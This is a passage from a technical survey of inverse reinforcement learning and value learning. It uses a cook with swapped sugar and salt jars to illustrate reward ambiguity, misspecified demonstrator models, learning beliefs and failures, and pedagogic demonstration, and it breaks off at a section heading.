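Problems arise when a learner assigns rewards only to states and actions and ignores where the action leads, as many methods do. Such a learner may record that reaching for a jar earns 9. If the robot is then in a kitchen where the jar is too heavy and always slips back onto the shelf, it earns 9 for every attempt and none of that is ever deducted. It will therefore keep reaching forever and ignore the open bag of sugar on the counter. The original formula would have given it nothing for a failed attempt, because the robot would still be empty-handed.

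Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if we can turn one into the other by shaping, by multiplying by a positive number, and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Results that never occur in that environment can have any reward. If nobody in the cook's kitchen can reach the top shelf, her behaviour fits any value she might place on what is up there, and a robot with longer arms may act on the wrong one.

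*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for maximum-entropy demonstrators. As long as the effects of actions and the discount stay the same, any reward function that explains the behaviour compares policies correctly. If either changes, the comparison can depend on which one the learner has picked. An extreme example sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the cook takes it, which amounts to claiming that she likes doing whatever she usually does. On a morning when she reaches left nine times in ten, reaching left earns log 0.9 and reaching right earns log 0.1. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, this reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly, and the same method would work for anyone who tries every action at least occasionally.

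A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the learner has found what the cook wants. Economists often get a unique answer by adding a convention, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. The convention may be sensible, but observing behaviour can't confirm it, and adding it can't correct a wrong assumption about what the cook believes.

The ambiguity makes it harder to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past changes offer little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated lower taxes. Two reward functions could fit those choices equally well but lead to different predictions about a tax cut.

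### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations in several different environments may settle a question that demonstrations in a single environment leave open, such as whether the cook wants the sugar or the jar with the blue lid. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough if the demonstrator is a maximum-entropy expert. They study which environments to use when demonstrations are expensive.

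Their learner estimates, for each available environment, how much the expert's behaviour would change if her reward function changed slightly. If some change would make no difference to her behaviour there, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The learner first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one it expects to give the most information about whatever is still uncertain.

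Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. They then prove that the learner's shortfall, measured by the expert's true reward, shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial round, the rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are to choose from. In an environment outside the available set, the learner may have a further error that more demonstrations don't reduce, caused by parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal.

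In one simulation, the learner had ten environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested what it had learned in 1,000 new environments. The worst shortfall was 0.126 if the learner chose where to watch, 0.196 if it took the environments in turn, and 0.244 if it stayed in a single one. Copying the expert without learning a reward function gave 0.200, so a reward function learned in a single environment transferred less well than copying. The best version skipped the initial round that the proof requires, so the theory doesn't yet fully explain the result. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing between them didn't help.

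Another experiment used 100 mazes in which the expert could earn rewards in three places. A learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the places she could still reach.

All this assumes that the expert knows how each environment works. Watching a cook in different kitchens will show whether she wants sugar or jars with blue lids, provided she knows what the jars contain. But if someone has secretly swapped the sugar and salt in every kitchen, she'll take salt each time, and a learner that assumes she knows what's in the jars will become more confident that she wants salt.

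### Any goal fits any behaviour

Varied environments help only if the learner can assume how the cook's wishes lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where it can't. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Observers see only the behaviour and have to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

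Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The proof is that, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function, so we can pair that planner with any reward function. For example, a cook might want nothing and act purely by rote, or she might want to make exactly the movement she is making at every moment, and succeed. She might also hate every movement she makes and always choose the one she hates most.

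Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the cook's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, since running the planner on the reward function generates that behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than a plain description of what she does. The silly pairs consist of such a description and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. A sensible account of what she wants and where she goes wrong contains more information, so it needs a longer program.

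We can't even tell whether she likes or loathes sugar by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner minimise instead of maximise, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

The result depends on the programming language. The correct pair could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so, so Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the argument holds for reasonable languages, and they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Watching the cook in more kitchens doesn't help either, because the same constructions work for her combined behaviour across all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the robot could do. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the robot does, its shortfall under some reward function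 is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. This is right, but the initial assumptions are modest. For example, the cook's friends never consider that she might hate everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind, and designers can try to build them into a robot. Those assumptions leave two sensible candidates, a cook who wants salt and one who wants sugar but hasn't noticed the swap. To choose between them, the robot has to find out whether she knew about the swap, which is an ordinary question of fact.

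### Which wrong models do harm

Human behaviour is too complex for any demonstrator model to be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors a learner can tolerate. Suppose the cook's behaviour follows one rule and the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner will find a reward function that produces her behaviour under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule robust to this error if that reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

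They prove that a rule is robust exactly when the cook's real behaviour is what the rule would predict for an equivalent reward function. The proof compares each reward function the cook might have with the one the learner would infer. The rule is robust only if the two are always equivalent, because then the learner's mistake does no harm. The theorem requires that there are finitely many states and actions, that the rule would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that the cook never does anything the rule makes impossible.

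An error in the learner's model of the cook is harmless if the rewards it infers are equivalent to hers. Suppose the learner assumes a β of 2, but the cook is more reliable and has a β of 4. Her behaviour is what the assumed rule predicts for someone with rewards twice as large. Doubling the rewards doesn't change their order, so the error is harmless. Now suppose the learner assumes that she knows the layout when she doesn't. Her behaviour is what the rule predicts for someone who wants salt, which is not equivalent to wanting sugar, as she does. Since some people do want salt, the learner can't detect from the data that its model is wrong.

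Replacing the Boltzmann rule with a better account of how people choose wouldn't solve this. Skalse and Abate prove that if an error corrupts some intermediate quantity, it affects everything computed from that quantity. The cook's false belief corrupts the values of her actions, so it affects the choices produced by any rule that uses those values.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the model causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred reward. The cook example shows why we shouldn't assume this. She is wrong only about the contents of two jars in her kitchen, but a learner that overlooks her mistake infers the opposite of her goal.

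Villin and colleagues found a case in which the damage stays in proportion to the expert's mistake. They assume that the expert is slightly wrong about the objective, and that in every environment she does what would be best under a reward function close to the true one. The learner's shortfall is then the usual error, which shrinks with more demonstrations, plus an amount proportional to the expert's own shortfall, which more demonstrations don't remove. For example, a cook who misreads "two spoonfuls" of sugar as "three" will add three in every kitchen, and a robot that learns from her will make cakes about as oversweet as hers.

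The cook with the swapped jars acts as if she wants salt when the lids are on and sugar when they are off, so no single reward function near the true one describes her in both conditions. This makes her mistake more damaging than misreading the recipe, but easier to detect. A learner that sees her in both conditions has a reason to doubt its assumption about what she knows. It gets no such reason from the cook who misread the recipe, because her behaviour is consistent.

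### Did she intend one thing?

There may be no single intended target for the learner to find. The cook who misread the recipe intends to add three spoonfuls, but she also intends to follow the recipe, which says two. Steiner (2019) raises this objection in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, which describes his failed attempts to design a machine that learns concepts from examples. He had hoped that the machine would learn the concept people intended, but came to doubt that there is always a unique one.

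Steiner argues that the explanation that best fits a set of human examples is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. If a realistic plastic strawberry fools people who are giving examples of strawberries, the best-fitting concept includes plastic strawberries. To avoid this, a machine has to treat the examples as a person's attempts to point at something, so it needs a model of the person. But when Steiner tried to imagine a detailed model of a person, he found no part of it that he could label as the person's values. He compares this to the old puzzle about heaps. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call one varies with the context. He thinks their judgments of what is good vary in the same way.

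The best reply is that the vagueness is real but not everywhere. There may be no fact about how many grains make a heap, but a lorryload of sand is clearly one. Similarly, if the cook never thought about whether she wanted caster or granulated sugar, there may be no fact about which she wanted, but it can still be clear that she didn't want salt. Steiner himself came to favour the intentional stance, on which we understand people by attributing to them the beliefs and goals that best make sense of what they do. On this approach, we judge a goal by how well it accounts for her behaviour across many situations, including ones that haven't happened. Wanting sugar explains why she reaches left, why she would pull a face at the cake and what she would take if the lids were off. The same approach resolves the case of the misread recipe. She means to add three spoonfuls because she means to follow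 the recipe, and she would add two if someone showed her the page again.

A robot can still act sensibly when several goals remain possible. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit the evidence and choosing the action whose worst result over that set is least bad. Suppose fetching only the wrong jar is a loss of 1, and fetching both jars is a loss of 0.1 because it clutters the counter. If the robot can't tell whether the cook wants sugar or salt, it should fetch both, which limits its loss to 0.1. This worst-case loss also measures how much the remaining ambiguity matters for the task.

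This reply works well for jars, but Steiner was thinking of human values as a whole. Reasonable interpretations of those values may differ so much that every available action is terrible under at least one of them. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution, and say that the learner must then collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

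## Can a learner recover the intention by modelling the demonstrator's mistakes?

A robot that knows the cook mistakes the salt jar for the sugar jar, and vice versa, can infer that she probably wants sugar when she takes salt. Discovering the mistake is harder, because her reaches for closed jars don't reveal it. Several methods are designed to recover goals from mistaken behaviour, and they differ mainly in how the learner finds out about the mistake.

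### Learning what a person believes

Reddy and colleagues start with tasks whose goals are known. Their learner needs a record of a person's actions on those tasks, the reward function for each task, and an accurate model of how the world works. It uses these to estimate the person's internal model, meaning what she expects each action to do.

Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that people choose by the same Boltzmann rule as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The difference is that an action's value depends on the results the person expects:

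value of an action = average, over the results she expects, of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Here the learner is given the reward and infers what the demonstrator expected her actions to do, whereas in ordinary IRL it is given the results of actions and infers the reward. It adjusts the beliefs it attributes to her until her actions look like good choices for someone with those beliefs. To do this, it fits the beliefs and the action values together, with a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation differ. The values vary from task to task, but the beliefs must be the same in all of them.

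In the cook example, someone has swapped the jars, and the learner considers it equally likely that she knows and that she doesn't. One morning she reads out that the recipe needs sugar, then reaches left. A cook with an outdated belief would reach left for sugar with probability 0.9, and a cook who knows the layout would do so with probability 0.1, so the learner's probability that her belief is outdated rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The next morning she reaches left without saying what she wants. The learner now assigns a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 to her wanting sugar. Without the first morning's observation, it would have assigned 0.50.

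Training with one known goal may not be enough to recover the demonstrator's beliefs about what her actions do. If every training task has the same target, the learner can explain any move by supposing that she expects it to lead straight there. That explanation usually fails once she has to reach other targets too, so Reddy and colleagues train on several. They also try restricting her expectations to results that some available action can actually produce, as if she had only mixed up the buttons. The algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but they found that this usually made her beliefs too hard to learn.

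They tested the method on a simulated user who moves around a grid of 49 squares and is wrong about what the buttons do. Pressing "left", for example, might move the user down. These false beliefs misled maximum causal entropy IRL when it assumed that the user understood the buttons. It recovered accurate rewards when it instead used the beliefs that the new algorithm had learned. A variant of an earlier algorithm, which estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

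The simulated user chose actions exactly as the learner assumed, so this result shows that the method works when its demonstrator model is right. To test whether the model fits real people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm searched for a version of the game's physics in which their choices would have made more sense, and found one that runs more slowly than the real game.

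The researchers then used this model to help the players. For each button press, the system predicted where the player would expect the craft to go, then took whichever action would bring it closest to there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

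This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence about what players believed about the physics. The craft also flew 30 per cent more slowly with assistance, and the study had no comparison in which the system only slowed it down. Players may also have understood the physics but been unable to plan or react quickly enough. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one. Whether a player misunderstands the physics or just can't apply it in time may not matter for inferring where she wants to land. It would matter for a robot designed to correct her, because explaining gravity would not help her react faster.

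The user study also inferred only the next position the player wanted, and the test of learning unknown rewards used simulated users. Both assume that the demonstrator's beliefs stay fixed, so the learner would need a new model for a cook who discovers the swap halfway through.

### Learning from failed attempts

If the cook makes only occasional mistakes, such as when her sleeve catches on the shelf, a learner may be able to identify those mornings by comparing them with the rest. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes earlier methods that tolerate a few unmarked bad demonstrations in this way, provided that most demonstrations are good. These methods would not help with the swapped jars, because there she goes wrong nearly every morning.

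A learner can do without a majority of good demonstrations if each one is labelled as a success or a failure. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, proposed a method that learns from both. They point out that failures are easy to obtain when a person is learning by trial and error, and that in some tasks it is easier to fail on purpose than to succeed.

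The method takes demonstrations already sorted into successes and failures, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that it extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The learned policy should still match the average features of the successes, but its features should also differ as much as possible from those of the failures. Training concentrates first on fitting the successes and then on the failures. In simulation and on data from a real robot, the method learned faster and generalised better than maximum causal entropy IRL, especially when there were few successes.

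Suppose the cook takes salt on nine mornings and sugar on one. Ordinary IRL infers that she prefers salt, but if someone marks the nine mornings as failures, this method infers that she prefers sugar. The method doesn't model the cause of the failures, so it makes the same inference whether a sleeve or a false belief caused them.

However, somebody has to know the mornings were failures. The cook carries on satisfied, and her friends, who think she wants salt, would mark them as successes. A failure label also doesn't identify which feature caused the failure. If she happened to use a wooden spoon on all nine mornings and a metal one on the tenth, the learner might conclude that she dislikes wooden spoons.

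A method that Grollman and Billard published in 2011 needs even more detail. It learns from people who never manage the task, but someone has to sort their failures by hand into those that overshoot the goal and those that undershoot it. Meltzoff's toddlers didn't need this sorting when the adult kept missing the button.

Later researchers have tried to learn more from failures. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises Shiarlis and colleagues' method for not fully analysing patterns of failure, and adds timing information from both successful and failed demonstrations. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the idea to language models trained on human preferences. There, a "failure" is a pair of answers that a reward model ranks wrongly or cannot clearly rank, so the mistake is made by the learner's model, not the person.

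### Several imperfect demonstrators

Shiarlis and colleagues still need some successful demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a learner can do without an optimal demonstrator if it has enough imperfect ones and knows a limit on how badly each one performs.

The limit concerns the demonstrator's shortfall, the difference between the most reward anyone could collect and the reward she does collect. For each demonstrator, the learner receives her behaviour and a number ε that her shortfall doesn't exceed. It then keeps every reward function that satisfies:

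best possible total − demonstrator's total ≤ ε

A reward function has to pass this test for every demonstrator, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of reward functions that pass. Several usually remain, and the learner picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor baseline, such as someone acting at random.

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the surviving set comes to the reward functions that make the best policy optimal. In the first, the set comes close if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are tight. In the second, it comes close if every seriously wrong reward function breaks at least one demonstrator's limit, even if no demonstrator behaves well. Both results assume that the stated limits are true.

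The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller elsewhere. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, a different one each time. The table gives the shortfall of the truly best policy under the reward function the learner chose, so 0 is ideal.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
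|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, all 20 demonstrators are poor. Maximum-entropy IRL learns little from them because it fits a reward to their combined behaviour, while the new method uses what each one does well. A small experiment with a language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and got the others wrong. The new method's reward ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method. A reward that treated all answers alike would have scored 50 per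 cent.

The portals are a favourable test, however, because the demonstrators are ignorant of different things. Suppose the values of sugar and salt add up to 1, and the cook, who cares only about sugar, takes salt every morning. Her true shortfall is 1. If we set the learner's upper bound on the shortfall at 0.1, it keeps only reward functions that value sugar at 0.55 or less, which excludes the correct one. If we set the bound at 1, it keeps every reward function and learns nothing from her. It needs another demonstrator who has the same tastes but makes different mistakes, such as a colleague who tastes before she pours.

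Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. But to check a reward function for the cook, we would need independent evidence of what she wants.

### Learning the mistake from examples

All these methods rely on some description of how behaviour relates to reward, even if it is only a limit on the shortfall. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without such a description. It uses the same kind of evidence as Reddy and colleagues, behaviour on tasks with known rewards.

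For each training task, the network receives recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another part predicts a state's reward from this list and the state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. The trained network can then produce a reward function from recordings of someone whose goal is unknown, and a robot can use that function to learn a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

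The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a place or carry an object there. In the gesture condition, the demonstrating arm only reached towards the destination and never picked anything up. In the hard condition, the demonstrating arm circled the wrong place. A score of 1 means the trained robot finished at the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than where it started.

| Task and demonstration | Reward inferred from behaviour | True reward supplied |
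|---|---|---|
| Carry an object, gesture only | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Reach a place, arm circles the wrong place | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Carry an object, arm circles the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less in all these conditions. The network also did well when the arm headed for a point on the opposite side from the goal, which is much like pointing at the wrong picture by a fixed rule. The network can learn to reverse an error of any size if each wrong point corresponds to exactly one goal.

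Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a simpler grid task designed by Shah and colleagues in 2019, with six kinds of biased demonstrator. The network recovered nearly all the available reward for all six, and matched or beat Shah and colleagues' method, which first learns a model of the demonstrator from known rewards and then reverses it.

This takes a lot of data. The main results used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 known rewards for each, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching and from 0.78 to 0.02 for carrying. Where the known rewards left gaps, the network sometimes produced reward functions that a robot could exploit without doing the task.

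Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predicted reward approaches the mean of the Bayesian posterior over rewards given the behaviour. The learner needs no stated prior or demonstrator model, because the training examples supply both. If it trains on kitchens where the jars have been swapped, 80 per cent of cooks haven't noticed, and half of all cooks want sugar, it will give sugar a value of 0.74 after a reach to the left. If every cook in the training data knows the layout, the value will be 0.10. The proof assumes that new people resemble those in the training data, so the first network will still give sugar a value of 0.74 when the cook does know the layout.

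### What if observers supply the labels?

In these experiments, a simulator supplied the true rewards. For real people, someone has to supply them, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave this problem to later work. If the cook supplies them, the network learns to predict what people like her want. If her friends instead watch the recordings and write down what they think she wanted, the network learns to predict what observers like them would infer.

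The proof holds no matter who writes the labels. The network approaches the average label for each kind of behaviour, so it learns to predict what the friends would say. If they all assume that she knows the layout and write "salt", it will predict salt, and more data will only bring it closer to their opinion. Supervised learning is therefore a straightforward way to recover the public target. But a researcher who collects labels from observers because they are cheaper may recover the public target instead of the intended one without noticing.

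Which ingredient a robot learns to fetch also depends on how the friends report their opinions. If the three friends who disagreed about the cook's absent-mindedness write down only their best guesses, the network gives sugar a value of 0.33. If they write down their probabilities, it gives sugar 0.58.

Demonstrators and observers could both label the same recordings. A learner could then predict both targets and flag cases where they differ. It would still need demonstrators' labels for enough misleading demonstrations, and those labels are the hardest to collect because neither the demonstrator nor the observer knows at the time that anything has gone wrong.

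### Inferring goals with a planner

A home robot may see a task only once or twice, and may have no collection of known goals to learn from. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to suggest what a person might be doing. Given one to three demonstrations, the system produces a short program that describes the goal, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size.

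A vision-language model proposes several such programs. For each one, a planner then estimates how reasonable the demonstration would have been if that program were the person's real goal. It applies the Boltzmann rule twice, to her choice of an overall plan and to the way she carried it out. It also considers plans she could have used but didn't, so a detour is evidence that she meant to stop somewhere only if there was a more direct way to do the rest of the task. Bohn and Frank's participants interpreted a turn towards one table in a similar way.

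Programs also score higher if they explain behaviour that would otherwise be unlikely. A person who only wants to put a mug on a coaster may tilt it on the way, so keeping it upright throughout supports a program that requires it to stay upright. The system sends the scores back to the vision-language model, which revises its suggestions over several rounds.

Zandonati and colleagues compared this with a version in which the vision-language model checks its own suggestions without the planner. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in new, simulated two-dimensional scenes.

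| Task | Demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

They also tested four long tasks with objects a real robot arm could handle. The full system found the right program for three of the four, while no version without the planner's scores found any. With three demonstrations, it planned correct behaviour for new scenes 57 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the scores. Four tasks are too few to tell how often the method would work in general, but the planner clearly contributes something the vision-language model lacks.

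However, the system can't recover a goal that the demonstrator failed to achieve. It first checks whether the demonstration satisfies a program, and gives the program a likelihood of zero if it doesn't. The cook put salt in the bowl, so "put sugar in the bowl" is ruled out, however strongly a cake recipe on the counter suggests it. "Pull the dumbbell apart" would be ruled out in the same way in Meltzoff's experiment. The usual form of the Boltzmann rule leaves some room for a slip, but this system only allows for inefficient ways of succeeding.

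A natural fix is to check each program against the kitchen as the cook believes it to be. She believes the left jar holds sugar, so her reach satisfies the sugar program. The system would then need a record of what she believes.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

*MindHelper*, the benchmark in which a robot fetches David's apple, comes with a system called MindClaw that keeps such a record. Its belief table lists where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. In the kitchen, the table might show that the sugar is in the right-hand jar and that the cook thinks it is in the left-hand one. At each step, a component called the Trigger determines whether the system updates the table, reasons about what someone believes or wants, acts, or does nothing.

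The benchmark runs in simulated homes and measures whether the robot helps at the right time, stays out of the way otherwise, and completes the task. MindClaw intervened in time in 35.7 per cent of the episodes that called for help, and correctly did nothing in 99.9 per cent of those that didn't. It completed the task in 14.4 per cent. Among the general-purpose models tested without this framework, GPT-5.4 completed the most tasks, at 3.8 per cent, and none intervened in time in more than about 12 per cent of the episodes that called for help. Two almost never did anything, which gave them nearly perfect scores for restraint. Newer models might do better.

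Without the belief table, MindClaw completed no tasks. This suggests that the table is useful, but probably exaggerates how useful, since the Trigger is designed to read the table and removing it disrupts the rest of the system. In a separate test without the Trigger's rules for familiar situations, task completion fell to 3.1 per cent, and the Trigger did nothing in about 61 per cent of the cases where it should have recorded a person's belief.

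The cook would be a hard case for MindClaw even if its table were correct. The benchmark's robot is supposed to keep quiet about a false belief until the belief gets in the way. David's belief visibly does, but the cook's causes no visible trouble until somebody eats the cake, so the robot would correct the cook too late.

### Where the evidence comes from

The methods need quite different things before they can tell that the cook wants sugar.

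| Method | What goes in | What it estimates | What comes out | What it would need in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning beliefs (Reddy and colleagues) | Behaviour on tasks with known goals | What the person expects her actions to do | Rewards for new tasks, or corrected actions | Some mornings after the swap when we know what she wants |
| Learning from failure (Shiarlis and colleagues) | Demonstrations marked as successes or failures | Weights on known features | A reward function and a policy | Someone to mark the salt mornings as failures |
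| Feasible reward sets (Kim and colleagues) | Several people's behaviour, with a limit on each one's shortfall | The reward functions within every limit | One reward function from that set | A true limit, and another cook who makes different mistakes |
| Supervised Reward Inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Many examples of behaviour with known rewards | The link from behaviour to reward | A reward function for a new person | Similar cooks whose goals we know |
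| Rational Inverse Reasoning (Zandonati and colleagues) | One to three demonstrations | Which program makes the behaviour most reasonable | A program for planning in new scenes | A change to the check, and a record of what she believes |
| MindClaw (*MindHelper*) | A continuous view of the home | Who believes what, and whether it blocks the task | An action, or none | To have watched the swap and seen that she missed it |

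In every row, the learner needs evidence about the mistake from outside the misleading demonstration, because behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from preferences. A better algorithm can use this evidence more efficiently but can't replace it.

The result also depends on who provides the evidence. Suppose the cook's friends tell Reddy and colleagues' learner that she wanted salt on the training mornings. Because she reaches left, for the jar that really holds salt, the learner infers that she knows the layout and interprets her later reaches as attempts to get salt. If the friends instead label successes and failures, they mark the salt mornings as successes, and if they set the limit on her shortfall, they set it near zero. With each of these methods, a learner designed to find the intended target infers the public one.

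The cook is a better source. She can't tell the robot that the jars are the wrong way round, because she doesn't know she is mistaken about them, but she can say "sugar" if it asks what she is reaching for.

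## Does deliberate teaching bring the two targets together?

If the cook knows that the robot is learning from her, she can choose her actions with its conclusions in mind, without waiting for it to ask. Suppose she keeps the sugar in the nearer jar, which has a blue lid. When she takes some, the robot can't tell whether she wants sugar, the nearer jar or the blue lid. She could move the sugar to a farther jar with a red lid while the robot watches, and then take some. Moving it would waste time if she only wanted to bake, but it leaves sugar as the only one of the three explanations that fits.

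A teacher tries to make the public target match the intended one. She predicts what an observer would infer from each possible action, and favours actions that point the observer to her real goal. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a teacher giving examples of even numbers. She could give 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. A random draw is equally likely to produce either set, but a learner who sees only twos will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

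### Reasoning about each other

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish four roles, which build on one another:

1. A literal demonstrator pursues her goal and ignores whoever is watching.
2. A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is literal and infers her goal with Bayes' theorem.
3. A pedagogic demonstrator works out what a literal learner would infer from each action, and favours the actions that reveal her goal.
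4. A learner that expects teaching assumes that the demonstrator is pedagogic and infers her goal on that assumption.

The standard IRL algorithms are literal learners. The series could continue with a demonstrator who plans for a learner that expects teaching, and so on. According to *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), such models get their predictive power from the first few steps.

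*Showing versus Doing* gives a formula for the pedagogic demonstrator:

P(path | goal) = P(goal | path)^α / sum of P(goal | path)^α over all paths

The probability on the right, P(goal | path), is the literal learner's posterior. α measures how strongly the teacher favours revealing paths. If α is 0, she picks a path at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always taking the most revealing one.

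Here is an example with invented numbers. The cook is walking to the fridge (goal A) or the larder (goal B), which are side by side at the far end of the kitchen. The robot considers the two goals equally likely and has to guess which one she has before she arrives. She can walk straight across or go round the table. Going round is only slightly longer if she is heading for the fridge, but much longer if she is heading for the larder. A literal cook therefore takes the direct path with probability 0.6 if her goal is A and 0.9 if it is B.

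A literal learner that sees her take the direct path gives A a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. If it sees her take the detour, it gives A a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Now suppose she is teaching with α = 2, so she weights each path by the square of the literal learner's posterior for her goal. If her goal is A, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for the direct path and 0.8² = 0.64 for the detour, so she takes the direct path with probability 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2. If her goal is B, the weights are 0.6² = 0.36 for the direct path and 0.2² = 0.04 for the detour, so she takes the direct path with probability 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, as before.

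A learner that expects teaching uses these new probabilities. It assigns A a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18 after the direct path and 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 after the detour.

| Path | Literal cook: A, B | Literal learner's probability for A | Teaching cook: A, B | Probability for A if the learner expects teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Detour | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.89 |

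The lines below show the average probability each learner gives to the true goal, with the averages under A and B weighted equally.

- Literal cook, literal learner: ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.56
- Literal cook, learner that expects teaching: ½ × (0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.89) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11) = 0.61
- Teaching cook, literal learner: ½ × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.64
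- Teaching cook, learner that expects teaching: ½ × (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.89) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11) = 0.75

The intended and inferred targets often differ in this kitchen, even though nobody has a false belief. A literal cook going to the fridge walks straight across 60 per cent of the time, which leads a competent observer to conclude that she is going to the larder. A cook who is teaching takes this less revealing path only 20 per cent of the time, so the mismatch becomes less common but doesn't disappear.

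### Do people teach like this?

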